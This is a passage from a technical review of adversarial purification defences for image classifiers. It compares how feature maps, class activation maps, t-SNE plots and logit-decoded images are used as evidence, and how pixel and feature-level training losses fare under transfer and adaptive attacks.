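From late 2018, researchers published pictures that show some of what Liao and colleagues' layer-by-layer curves leave out, such as where in the image the features had changed. Some pictures map single features. Others show the regions that raise a class score, the features of many images at once, or images decoded from the logits. Most of the pictures come from papers that proposed a defence, so it matters how the researchers chose their examples and attacks.

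### Feature maps

A convolutional layer passes many small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map or channel, that shows how strongly the filter responded at each position. Displayed as an image, the map is bright where the response was strong. Researchers can compare a filter's map for an attacked image with its map for the clean original.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, plotted feature maps from a block of layers in the middle of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Their PGD attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 of 256 steps. In one example, it made the network label a digital clock as a space heater. The map for the clean photograph was active mainly at informative parts of the picture, while the map for the attacked photograph also had strong activations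 in regions with no relevant content. Their other examples followed the same pattern.

The attacker has to keep the change to each pixel small, but no such limit applies to the features. Xie and colleagues attribute the stray activations to error amplification, and argue that these activations can overwhelm those caused by the real content. The maps also show errors on empty background, so the classifier picks up evidence from areas with no real content.

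A few maps are a small sample, since each block at this depth of a ResNet-50 outputs 512. Xie and colleagues describe the map in their first example as randomly selected and the others as typical. The choice of map matters if attacks disturb some channels more than others. *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2022) assumes that they do, and its denoising layer therefore weights each channel separately. A map also doesn't show how much the later layers rely on it, so noise in a channel that barely affects the label looks as bad as noise in one that determines it.

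Xie and colleagues concede that feature noise, though easy to see, is hard to measure. Changing a network's architecture or training tends to change the size of all its features, so noise levels in two networks are not directly comparable. This is less of a problem for purifiers, which leave the classifier unchanged. Liao and colleagues' relative error E_l compares two images inside one fixed classifier, and researchers could report it alongside any pair of feature maps.

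Xie and colleagues built their defence into the classifier instead of using a purifier. They inserted four denoising blocks and trained the whole network on attacked images. The best version of these blocks replaces each feature with a weighted average of the features at all positions, giving more weight to similar ones. Feature maps from just before and after a block show that it removes much of the visible noise. In the main tests, the attacker had full access to the network, including the blocks. Under a ten-step PGD attack, a ResNet-152 with the blocks reached 55.7% accuracy, compared with 52.5% for the same network adversarially trained without them. Most of the robustness therefore came from adversarial training, and the blocks added only about three points even though they made the maps much cleaner.

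### Feature maps after super-resolution

*Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) includes the same kind of picture for a purifier with no feature-level loss. The method first applies wavelet denoising to suppress faint, fine-scale patterns. A super-resolution network then doubles the image's width and height and fills in detail. This network was trained to enlarge ordinary photographs, without attacked images or a classifier. *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as relying only on pixel loss.

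Mustafa and colleagues plotted ResNet-50 feature maps for clean, attacked and purified versions of three photographs. The attack was a single gradient step of 10/255. The attacked maps had the same stray activations that Xie and colleagues had found, and purification removed most of them. This is evidence that a purifier can restore features without a feature-level loss.

Three photographs are too few to show how often this happens, but Mustafa and colleagues also ran the attack on 5,000 photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Accuracy fell to 6.1%, and purification raised it to 64.9%. The classifier still mislabelled about a third of the purified photographs, and Mustafa and colleagues do not discuss what the maps look like in those cases.

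Another of their experiments suggests that much of the recovery did not come from restoring pixels. They enlarged the attacked images by copying each pixel into a two-by-two block, so every pixel kept its attacked value. The table gives the accuracy of Inception v3 on 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition. None of the attackers knew about the defence, and the iterative attacks had a budget of 16/255.

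| Attack | No defence | Pixels copied | Super-resolution | Denoising and super-resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 94.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| Single step, 10/255 | 23.1% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| Iterative | 10.1% | 86.4% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| Iterative, random resizing | 1.7% | 36.0% | 48.9% | 63.8% |
| Iterative, momentum | 1.4% | 81.4% | 89.4% | 89.8% |
| Iterative, momentum and random resizing | 0.6% | 16.1% | 26.1% | 28.7% |

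Enlarging the image by copying pixels raised accuracy against the plain iterative attack from 10.1% to 86.4%, almost as high as super-resolution did. This is likely because the attack fits its perturbation to the classifier at one image size, so enlarging the image makes the perturbation less effective. Results from attacks that randomly resize and pad the image while computing the perturbation support this explanation. These attacks favour perturbations that work at several sizes, and enlargement helped much less against them. When momentum was added, even the full method reached only 28.7% accuracy.

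Super-resolution still did 17 points better than copying against the single-step attack. The feature maps were made with the same type of attack, so the cleaner maps may partly reflect a real removal of the attack. Maps for images enlarged by copying would have helped to separate the two effects, but Mustafa and colleagues did not include any.

The purified images were not exact copies of the originals. In an example that Mustafa and colleagues analysed, a sparse trace of the attack remained, and the output had more fine detail than the original, especially along the edges of objects. The maps show that a network trained without any feature-level loss can restore features in some cases, but because of these differences they do not show that a close pixel match restores them.

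The result depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Accuracy under the iterative attack fell from 90.1% to 30.7% when the attacker knew both stages of the defence. Mustafa and colleagues also tried BPDA and EOT, and report that EOT with a budget of 8/255 lowered accuracy by only 8.9 points, which does not offset the larger drop at 16/255.

Even attackers unaware of the defence may do more damage than Mustafa and colleagues found. They reported 95.9% accuracy for Inception v3 under the momentum attack. Liu and colleagues retested the released super-resolution model under an attack of the same type and budget and measured 29.4%. Both tests used photographs that Inception v3 had originally classified correctly. Liu and colleagues do not explain the gap, which could come from differences in the attack's other settings, such as the number of steps.

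### Class activation maps

A class activation map combines many feature maps into one heat map for a chosen class. Many classifiers average each of their final feature maps over all positions, then compute each logit as a weighted sum of these averages. Let A_k(i, j) be the value of feature map k at position (i, j), and let w_k be the weight that connects map k to the chosen class. The heat map is

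M(i, j) = Σ_k w_k · A_k(i, j)

A high value of M at a position means the features there raise the class score. The average of M over all positions equals the class's logit, apart from a constant. Grad-CAM, a later version that also works for other architectures, replaces w_k with the average gradient of the class score with respect to map k and usually sets negative values to zero.

Mustafa and colleagues plotted these heat maps for Inception v3's top prediction. The maps covered distinctive parts of the object in clean photographs but shifted to noisy patches elsewhere in attacked ones. After super-resolution of the attacked images, the maps again resembled those for the clean photographs.

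Liu and colleagues report a similar result for their own purifier. It divides the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches, obscures the information in some of them, and reconstructs these using the rest. It does this for every group of patches and assembles the results into a complete image. This makes it harder for the attack in a patch to carry over into the same place in the output. The training objective adds the L1 pixel distance to a feature distance computed with VGG-19, a separate pretrained network.

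Liu and colleagues used Grad-CAM on a ResNet-101 under a PGD attack. The heat maps for clean images followed the objects, while those for attacked images had no obvious relation to them. They describe the maps for purified images as basically the same as those for clean images.

The attacker did not know about the purifier. In the same setting, purification raised the accuracy of a ResNet-101 from 0.7% to 75.7%, so about a quarter of the purified images still got the wrong label. Liu and colleagues do not discuss heat maps for these failures. They also show no heat maps for a purifier trained on pixels alone, and every version in their comparison of losses has a VGG-19 feature term. The restored heat maps therefore cannot be attributed to that term.

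The comparison of losses suggests that the choice of layers matters. Adding features from earlier VGG-19 layers improved accuracy on clean images and under a single-step attack, but reduced accuracy under three iterative attacks designed to transfer well between models.

Another problem is that each heat map is specific to one class. Mustafa and colleagues plotted the class the network predicted, so the map for a successfully attacked image used the wrong class's weights and could differ from the clean map even if the underlying features had hardly changed. Once the purifier restores the label, the map uses the right class's weights again, so part of the visual recovery repeats the accuracy result. Plotting the true class for the clean, attacked and purified images would avoid this. Liu and colleagues do not state which class they plotted.

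Matching heat maps do not guarantee the right label either. Suppose a clean photograph of a cat has a logit of 8 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". A purified version could have the same "cat" map, and so the same "cat" logit, but a logit of 9 for "dog", which would make the label wrong. Researchers also often rescale each heat map to its own maximum, so halving every value leaves the picture unchanged but halves the contribution to the logit.

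### Testing heat maps

A heat map could look sensible without depending on what the classifier has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods for this problem in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency map is their general term for a picture that highlights the parts of an input relevant to a prediction. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them. A map that reflects what the network learned should change considerably in both cases.

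Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed. Their maps hardly changed when the model's weights were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Grad-CAM passed both tests. Liu and colleagues' heat maps therefore come from a method that depends on the classifier, which is necessary for them to count as evidence about its features.

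Adebayo and colleagues also found that comparing maps by eye can mislead. With two other methods, the maps still showed a recognisable bird after several blocks of an Inception v3 had been randomised. But the rank correlation between the old and new maps, taking account of sign, had fallen to around zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The choice of similarity score also matters, since by SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps before and after randomisation were about as similar as those of the two methods that failed.

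This weakens Liu and colleagues' comparison, since they judged the clean and purified heat maps by eye. A stronger test would measure the rank correlation over a whole test set, separately for purified images that the classifier labels correctly and those it labels incorrectly. If the maps matched equally well in both groups, the match would be little evidence that the purifier had restored the prediction.

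Passing the randomisation test shows that a saliency map depends on the model's weights, but not that the highlighted region caused the prediction. Researchers sometimes draw the stronger conclusion. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a classifier that produces its own saliency maps, and treats the low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

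### t-SNE plots

Heat maps cover one image at a time. A t-SNE plot instead represents many images as points on a plane and tries to put images with similar features close together. For images i and j with features f_i and f_j, the method first computes a neighbour probability:

p(j | i) ∝ exp(−‖f_i − f_j‖² / 2σ_i²)

The width σ_i varies from image to image, so that each has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The method then gives the images positions y_i and y_j on the plane and computes a second probability from these:

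q(i, j) ∝ 1 / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)

It moves the points until the second set of probabilities matches the first as closely as possible.

In *General Adversarial Defense Against Black-box Attacks via Pixel Level and Feature Level*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) plotted the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The clean images formed a cluster for each class, but under a PGD attack the classes mixed. After purification, the attacked images formed class clusters again, and purified clean images kept theirs. Xu and colleagues found similar patterns in networks that locate objects or label each part of a scene.

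The plots show that the purified images' features are again grouped by class. They cover far more images than the feature maps do, so the pattern is less likely to come from a few convenient examples. Checking this grouping is closer to the classifier's task than comparing pixels, because the features of a purified cat image can fall among those of other cat images without matching those of its own clean original.

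Distances on the plot are much less informative. Because σ_i adapts to the local density, a tight cluster and a loose one can appear about the same size. The method mainly penalises placing true neighbours far apart, and it only weakly constrains the distance between clusters that were already separate. The layout can also change with the random starting positions and the chosen number of neighbours. A gap between a clean and a purified cluster therefore does not measure feature distance, and positions in different panels are not comparable if each panel comes from a separate run.

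The plot does not show the classifier's decision boundaries either. An image near the edge of the right cluster, or even inside it, can still get the wrong label. Only accuracy figures show how many images are misclassified.

Xu and colleagues' result is also somewhat circular. Their training objective directly rewards features that lie close together within a class and far apart between classes, so successful training should produce clusters. They plotted only the purifier trained with the full objective, although they had also trained versions with pixel-level losses alone. Plots of both would have shown whether pixel training leaves the classes mixed. The paper is about transfer attacks, so the plots are not evidence about an attacker who also targets the purifier.

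Xu and colleagues supplement the plots with the Proxy-A distance, which measures how well a separate model can tell two sets of images apart. If the model's error rate is κ, the distance is 2(1 − 2κ), so perfect separation gives 2 and guessing gives 0. During training, the distance between purified attacked images and purified clean images fell towards zero.

The Proxy-A distance compares whole sets, not each image with its own original. If a purifier turned every attacked cat into a convincing dog and every attacked dog into a convincing cat, the purified and clean sets could be indistinguishable even though all the labels would be wrong. A t-SNE plot coloured by true class would reveal the swap, which the Proxy-A distance would miss.

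Mustafa and colleagues ran a similar test on images purified by super-resolution. They retrained part of an Inception v3 to distinguish clean images from attacked ones, with 99.6% accuracy. It labelled about 91% of the purified images as clean. The purified images also lay with the clean ones in a plot of the network's features made with principal component analysis, which projects the features onto the directions in which they vary most. Three directions held 90% of the variation, so distances on the plot are more faithful than in t-SNE.

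However, these features came from a network retrained to detect attacks, not from the classifier under attack. An image can pass a detector and still be misclassified. After purification, Inception v3 correctly classified only about 32% of the 5,000 photographs when the attack used momentum and random resizing.

### Images decoded from logits

The last kind of picture is made from the classifier's final outputs, called logits. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to turn an image's logits into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. The generator also takes random numbers as input, which let it vary details that the logits do not determine. During training, a second network scores each picture on whether it looks natural and fits the logits.

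One study trained generators to reconstruct images from the logits of two ImageNet ResNet-152 classifiers, one ordinary and one made robust by adversarial training. The generators recovered colours, textures and much of the scene from both sets of logits, but the robust network's reconstructions were closer to the originals. Four people compared pairs of reconstructions for 64 images and preferred the robust network's version 76.5% of the time. The average LPIPS distance to the original, where lower means more similar, was 0.31 for the robust network and 0.38 for the ordinary one.

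Teterwak and colleagues then attacked both networks with a single gradient step that could change each pixel by 0.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about three times the common limit of 8/255. They displayed only images they had successfully attacked on both networks, so the examples do not show how often attacks succeed.

For the ordinary network, the attack could change the decoded picture substantially. A fire engine changed colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine. For the robust network, the main objects and shapes mostly survived, although the label was wrong. Teterwak and colleagues also found that when the robust network misclassified unattacked photographs, the decoded pictures were still faithful to the originals. They concluded that these errors come from badly placed decision boundaries, not from a faulty representation of the image.

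A classifier can therefore give the wrong label even when the right picture can still be decoded from its logits. ImageNet classifiers produce 1,000 logits, and the decoded picture can depend on all of them, while the label depends only on which is largest. If the top two are close, a small change can swap their order and leave the rest almost unchanged, which agrees with the margin condition.

The decoded picture can also change without any change in the label. Teterwak and colleagues added the same constant to every logit, which leaves the order of the classes and their probabilities unchanged. For the robust network, this altered the decoded picture's contrast and sharpness, and with larger shifts three hockey players appeared to merge into one. A visible difference between two decoded pictures is therefore weak evidence of a difference that matters for classification.

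The generator was trained on the logits of ordinary photographs, so it may decode the unusual logits of an attacked image poorly. The distorted fire engine could partly be the generator's error. The generator also fills in plausible details that were not in the logits. Teterwak and colleagues did not test a purifier, so their pictures show what an attack does to the logits but not whether purification reverses it.

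One of their measurements bears more directly on whether looking like the original is enough. They fed decoded pictures of 500 unattacked images from 50 classes back into the classifiers. When the robust network had classified the original correctly, it gave the decoded picture the same class only 54% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary network. The decoded pictures are not close pixel matches, since objects may shift or appear mirrored, and their low resolution may also make them harder to classify. Many still resemble the original at a glance, but the classifiers assign about half of the decoded pictures to a different class.

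## 2019–2022: adding feature-level losses to pixel losses

Liao and colleagues' denoiser restored most labels by matching the classifier's logits, with no pixel term in its loss. Most later purifiers combined pixel and feature-level losses. Their designers wanted correct features, and many also wanted one purifier to protect classifiers it had never trained with. They expected the pixel loss to help.

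### Matching the features of a separate network

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) introduced the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*. They wanted to place it in front of any vision system without retraining, so they trained it without class labels or the classifier it would protect. The features in its loss come from VGG-16, a separate image classifier with fixed weights.

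Training alternates between two steps. First, an attack adds random noise to a clean image and then changes the pixels, within an L∞ limit, to move the VGG-16 features as far as possible from those of the original. The purifier then learns to undo the change by minimising

L = L_feat + 0.01 · L_pix + 0.005 · L_real

L_feat is the mean absolute difference between the VGG-16 features of x̂ and x, and L_pix is the L2 pixel distance ‖x̂ − x‖. L_real is low when a discriminator network cannot distinguish purified images from clean ones. The three terms are on different scales, so their weights do not measure how much each one influences training.

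The features come from the third convolutional layer of VGG-16's third block, near the middle of the network. Naseer and colleagues chose this layer because attacks on it transferred best to other classifiers. They believe that the first layers respond to low-level patterns and that the last ones are too specific to the class labels. Liao and colleagues had matched the last convolutional layer or the logits, where few or no layers remain to enlarge an error. A middle layer has more layers after it that can enlarge an error, but other networks are more likely to share its features.

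The pixel term is meant to encourage smooth images, since adversarial patterns resemble noise. Removing it reduced accuracy only slightly. Without the feature term, the purifier did not converge to anything useful. This failure is weaker evidence against pixel losses than it seems, because the remaining pixel term had a weight chosen to supplement the feature term.

The main tests used transfer attacks with a budget of 16/255 on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. The strongest attack, computed jointly on four other classifiers, succeeded 82.6% of the time against Liao and colleagues' denoiser, 84.9% against super-resolution and 31.9% against NRP. Liao and colleagues' denoiser was slightly better against a plain single-step attack computed on Inception v3, which succeeded 2.1% of the time against it and 3.2% against NRP. The benefit of NRP was therefore largest against attacks designed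 to transfer well. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) later used autoencoders to compute perturbations, which consistently raised the attack success rate against classifiers defended by NRP.

### Matching class activation features

Zhou, Wang and colleagues left out the pixel loss in *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021) because small pixel errors can grow as they pass through the classifier. They measured the error in the classifier's later layers instead.

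A class activation map adds up the weighted feature maps w_k·A_k of the last convolutional layer. Zhou and colleagues keep these products separate and use the weights for the predicted class, so the class activation features are the list

Φ = (w_1·A_1, w_2·A_2, …, w_K·A_K)

An attack first changes the image to move its features Φ as far as possible from those of the clean image x. The denoiser then learns to reduce the L2 distance ‖Φ(x̂) − Φ(x)‖ between the features of its output x̂ and those of x. A small additional discriminator loss is used to restore fine texture.

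They also tried matching the feature maps and the class weights separately:

‖A(x̂) − A(x)‖ + ‖w(x̂) − w(x)‖

The weights depend on the image only through the predicted class, so the second term changes only when the prediction does. Most of the useful signal must come from the first term, which compares the same layer as Liao and colleagues' feature loss, so the class weighting that gives the method its name does not seem to be what made it work. On CIFAR-10, this version was more accurate than the version that matched Φ under every attack in the main tests. Under AutoAttack, for example, it reached 88.2%, compared with 85.7%.

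Liao and colleagues' denoiser reached 54.3% in the same test, where the attacker did not know about the purifier. Part of that gap may come from the training attacks, since the older purifiers were trained on a different attack from the new purifier. In a fairer comparison, Zhou and colleagues replaced the class activation loss with a mean squared pixel error and kept the discriminator. They found that this version did not protect the classifier adequately.

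### Testing the losses one by one

Xu and colleagues, whose t-SNE plots appeared in the previous section, made the most detailed comparison of losses. They trained the same purifier with different combinations of losses and tested each version on the same attacks. The full objective has four main parts.

The pixel loss differs from the usual one. Let x̂_c be the purifier's output for the clean image. A traditional pixel loss compares both outputs with the clean original:

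‖x̂_c − x‖ + ‖x̂ − x‖

Xu and colleagues instead compare the purified attacked image with the purified clean image:

‖x̂_c − x‖ + ‖x̂ − x̂_c‖

All the norms here are L1. By the triangle inequality, the new loss is never smaller than ‖x̂ − x‖, so reducing it to zero would still give an exact copy of the original. The two losses differ when some error remains. If the purifier blurs clean and attacked images in the same way, the blur cancels out in the second term of the new loss, which then measures only what the attack has changed in the output. Another reason, according to Xu and colleagues, is that two outputs of the same network start out closer together and are easier to align.

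They use a discriminator and a "perceptual" loss, which compares VGG-16 features, alongside the pixel loss. They count the perceptual loss as pixel-level because VGG-16 is not the classifier under attack and is used to make the images look alike. The "pixel-only" results therefore seem to include some feature matching, though not with the classifier's own features.

The feature loss is the L1 distance between the classifier's second-to-last-layer features for each purified image and those for the clean original. The task loss is the classifier's ordinary classification loss on the purified images, computed with the true labels.

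The class-centre losses use two averages for each class in a training batch, one of the clean images' features and one of the purified attacked images' features. The first term pulls these two averages together, the second pulls each purified image's features towards its class average, and the third pushes the averages of different classes apart.

The table gives accuracy with each combination. In these transfer attacks, the attacker computes perturbations on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and applies them to a WideResNet classifier. In the last column, the purifier was trained with the WideResNet but protects a ResNet-50. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet with small images.

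| Losses | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, PGD | Tiny-ImageNet, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD, new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 95.1% | 2.1% | 7.5% | 19.2% | 8.2% |
| Traditional pixel | 92.9% | 49.5% | 39.3% | 32.0% | 18.1% |
| Traditional pixel, feature and task | 92.5% | 74.1% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 59.9% |
| New pixel | 90.4% | 66.4% | 46.4% | 34.3% | 44.5% |
| New pixel, feature and task | 90.7% | 78.2% | 53.4% | 46.1% | 67.1% |
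| All, including class centres | 90.7% | 81.4% | 54.0% | 46.4% | 73.3% |

Adding the feature and task losses to the traditional pixel loss raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 49.5% to 74.1%. Changing only the pixel-level losses raised it from 49.5% to 66.4%, about two thirds of that gain, so a weak result for one pixel loss doesn't show how well others can do. With the better pixel loss, the feature and task losses added 12 points instead of 25.

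The last column shows that features from one classifier can help protect another. Adding the feature and task losses to the pixel loss gained 42 points on the new classifier, more than on the classifier used in training. This supports the idea that different classifiers are sensitive to some of the same residuals.

The choice of loss mattered much less under DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small perturbation that just crosses the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the traditional pixel loss alone reached 84.4% and the full method reached 90.4%. DeepFool probably leaves the image so close to the boundary that removing part of the perturbation restores the label.

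### Separating the feature loss from the labels

The step from 49.5% to 74.1% adds the task loss as well as feature matching, so it does not show the effect of feature matching alone. A purifier can learn from labels alone to produce images that the classifier labels correctly, as Liao and colleagues' class-label version did. Xu and colleagues also removed losses from the full method one at a time. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, and its bottom two rows come from the previous comparison.

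| Removed from the full method | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.7% | 81.4% |
| Pixel reconstruction | 87.3% | 72.8% |
| Perceptual loss (VGG-16) | 88.4% | 78.6% |
| Feature reconstruction | 91.8% | 60.7% |
| Task loss | 92.6% | 62.5% |
| Pulling clean and purified class averages together | 90.3% | 70.6% |
| Pulling images towards their class average | 90.8% | 71.3% |
| Pushing class averages apart | 91.1% | 73.8% |
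| All three class-centre losses | 90.7% | 78.2% |
| All feature, task and class-centre losses | 90.4% | 66.4% |

Removing feature reconstruction lowered accuracy under attack by 21 points, and removing pixel reconstruction lowered it by nine. Both versions kept the task loss, so labels alone did not make up for the missing feature loss. On clean images, removing feature reconstruction raised accuracy by about a point, while removing pixel reconstruction lowered it by more than three, which suggests that the pixel term helps preserve ordinary image content.

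The bottom rows make the sizes of these effects hard to trust. Removing feature reconstruction alone left 60.7%, but removing it together with the task and class-centre losses left 66.4%. Removing any one class-centre loss lowered accuracy by between eight and 11 points, while removing all three lowered it by only three. The remaining losses may work against each other when one is missing, because Xu and colleagues chose the weights for the complete set. For example, pushing class averages apart could do harm if nothing keeps them close to the averages of the clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, removing feature reconstruction alone did less damage than removing the whole group, as one would expect.

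The feature loss clearly contributes to the full method on all three datasets. The 21-point drop does not measure how much the feature loss would add to a pixel loss alone. Measuring that would require a version trained with pixel and feature reconstruction but no labels.

### Do pixel similarity and accuracy rise together?

Xu and colleagues also measured how close the purified images were to the originals, and compared their method with six others that they retrained. One of these, the feature pyramid decoder, combines denoising with image restoration at several levels of a network. The table gives PSNR (higher means closer to the original) and accuracy on CIFAR-10.

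| Purifier | Clean input: PSNR / accuracy | PGD: PSNR / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | 23.70 dB / 39.9% | 23.54 dB / 38.7% |
| APE-GAN | 27.52 dB / 90.2% | 23.77 dB / 41.9% |
| Super-resolution | 24.58 dB / 48.0% | 24.05 dB / 47.2% |
| Feature pyramid decoder | 24.64 dB / 48.5% | 24.16 dB / 47.6% |
| NRP | 27.81 dB / 91.8% | 25.03 dB / 79.0% |
| Liao and colleagues' denoiser | 27.43 dB / 89.8% | 25.24 dB / 80.0% |
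| Xu and colleagues' purifier | 27.69 dB / 90.7% | 25.52 dB / 81.4% |

Under PGD, the seven purifiers rank in the same order by PSNR as by accuracy, and the two rankings also match on CIFAR-100. In the 2017 experiment, by contrast, the U-Net with the lower pixel error was the less accurate purifier under unaware attacks.

PSNR and accuracy agree partly because some purifiers lower both by damaging every image, attacked or not. With Defense-GAN, super-resolution and the feature pyramid decoder, accuracy was below 50% even on clean images, and attacks lowered it by only about one point. APE-GAN is more relevant because it handled clean images well. Under attack, its PSNR fell by almost 4 dB and its accuracy by 48 points, so pixel error and misclassification did increase together.

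The comparison also leaves out the attacked images themselves. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the attacked images' PSNR must be at least 30.2 dB by the usual definition. That is higher than for any purified image in the table, yet the classifier got only 2.1% of the attacked images right. Every purifier in the table raised accuracy while moving the images further from the originals, on average. As in 2017, the images most similar to the originals by pixel were the ones classified least accurately.

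PSNR may still be useful for comparing purifiers that leave similar kinds of residual. If the residual is mostly blur or lost detail, reducing it should generally help the classifier.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2021) made a more controlled comparison in *AdvFilter*, using the same U-Net design with two kinds of output. One version estimates noise to subtract, as Liao and colleagues' denoiser does. The other estimates a small filter for each pixel, which replaces the pixel with a weighted combination of its neighbours. They trained each version with an L1 pixel loss and, separately, with an L1 feature loss. They tested on 1,000 photographs from the NIPS 2017 competition, using a ResNet-50 classifier and PGD attacks that did not account for the purifier.

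| Attack limit per pixel | No purifier | Subtraction, pixel loss | Subtraction, feature loss | Filters, pixel loss | Filters, feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 91.3% | 91.4% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| 0.001 | 26.8% | 29.5% | 53.2% | 48.4% | 54.9% |
| 0.003 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.03 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 10.8% | 3.4% |

With subtraction, the result at 0.001 resembles the one from 2017. The pixel loss gave a better PSNR than the feature loss (31.8 dB vs. 30.1 dB) but much lower accuracy. With filters, the pixel loss again gave the better PSNR (32.4 dB vs. 29.9 dB), but its accuracy was only six points lower. A filter can only mix pixel values already in the image, which may limit how much of the fine adversarial pattern it can leave in place.

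The advantage of feature matching was less consistent at the other attack strengths. The pixel-trained filters did better on clean images and on the two strongest attacks shown, although no version did well at a strength of 0.03, which is close to the common limit of 8/255.

The choice of training attacks mattered more than the loss. Huang and colleagues retrained the pixel-trained filters on strong attacks only, and accuracy at 0.001 rose from 48.4% to 75.8%. At 0.03 it rose from 3.1% to 29.8%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 79.1%. They did not compare these filters with a feature-trained filter trained on the same attacks, so it is unclear whether the feature loss would have kept its lead.

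### Attackers who include the purifier

Researchers measured these gains from feature losses mostly against attacks that didn't account for the purifier. Athalye and Carlini's attack on the logit-guided denoiser had already shown that such gains are weak evidence of robustness.

Naseer and colleagues tested NRP against an attacker who knows about it. In one test, the attacker trained a similar purifier, attacked it with BPDA and transferred the result to the real one. In another, they included NRP itself in a targeted PGD attack with a budget of 16/255. They added a random change to each image before purifying it, and accuracy was about 63%, compared with 0.7% without a defence.

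The second test is closer to a real adaptive attack but still weak. The attack took only ten steps and used BPDA, even though NRP is a differentiable network and the attacker could compute its gradient directly. Naseer and colleagues also do not mention using EOT to handle the random changes.

Results for the class activation denoiser show how much BPDA's approximation can matter. Zhou and colleagues measured 48.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack with BPDA. When the attacker had a copy of the denoiser and attacked it together with the classifier as one network, accuracy under PGD fell to 4.8%. Liao and colleagues' denoiser did slightly worse, at 1.9%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that full access destroys the protection and left the problem for later work.

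Xu and colleagues tested only an attacker who trains a copy of the purifier. The classifier kept 74.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their purifier and 72.4% with NRP, and they concluded that BPDA could not get around their defence. But the attacker never has the real purifier, so the result measures how well attacks transfer between purifiers.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues, largely the same group that had built the class activation denoiser, tested NRP more strictly in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021). They placed purifiers in front of classifiers already made robust by adversarial training. The attacker had full access to both the purifier and the classifier, with a budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two such classifiers. The purifiers were trained with classifier A but not classifier B. The last row is the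 group's own purifier, JATP.

| Purifier | A, AutoAttack | B, clean | B, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 82.4% | 43.3% |
| APE-GAN | 16.4% | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Liao and colleagues' denoiser | 17.4% | 82.6% | 7.9% |
| NRP | 18.5% | 82.4% | 13.7% |
| JATP | 43.3% | 83.7% | 41.7% |

Each of the three older purifiers made classifier A much less robust than it was on its own, the problem Gu and Rigazio had found in 2014. Training on features did not prevent this. Under AutoAttack, the two purifiers trained on features, NRP and Liao et al.'s denoiser, were only one or two points better than APE-GAN, which is trained on pixels. Under PGD on classifier B, they were clearly worse than APE-GAN. Their large advantage under transfer attacks did not carry over to these attacks, but the purifiers have different architectures, so this does not show that feature losses cause the weakness.

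The adaptive attack also made the purified images a worse pixel match for the originals. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, purification more than doubled the attacked images' average L1 distance to the originals, from 7.51 to 18.68.

### Training the purifier against adaptive attacks

Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to the purifier's training images. Designers usually generate these by attacking the classifier alone, so the purifier never trains on inputs chosen to exploit its own weaknesses. Zhou's group retrained APE-GAN and Liao and colleagues' denoiser on attacks against the purifier and classifier together, keeping the original losses. Robustness improved significantly but remained below that of the classifier alone.

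Their own method, joint adversarial training based pre-processing (JATP), repeats such attacks throughout training. At each step, an attack alters the image to disturb the combined system's features as much as possible. Training then updates the purifier's weights to reduce that disturbance, while the classifier stays fixed.

The loss has three parts. A label-based term raises the probability of the true class and lowers that of the strongest wrong class. A feature term compares the classifier's features for the purified attacked image with those for the purified clean image. It has more weight when the classifier gives the clean image's true class a low probability. A pixel term penalises the L2 distance between the purified attacked image and the clean original.

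In the ablation, removing either the label term or the feature term greatly reduced robustness. Removing the pixel term mainly reduced protection for classifiers that the purifier had not trained with. Zhou and colleagues explain that the clean images are the same for every classifier, whereas features depend on the classifier.

With JATP, classifier A reached 43.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than twice what it reached with any of the older purifiers, but it reached 44.1% with no purifier at all. Under PGD, JATP also lowered the accuracy of classifier B and two others by 1.6 to 1.8 points, although it raised their accuracy on clean images by up to 1.3 points. Joint training removed most of the harm that a purifier can do to a robust classifier, but it did not make the classifiers more robust against these attacks.

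## 2020–2025: pixel and output losses compared under certified robustness

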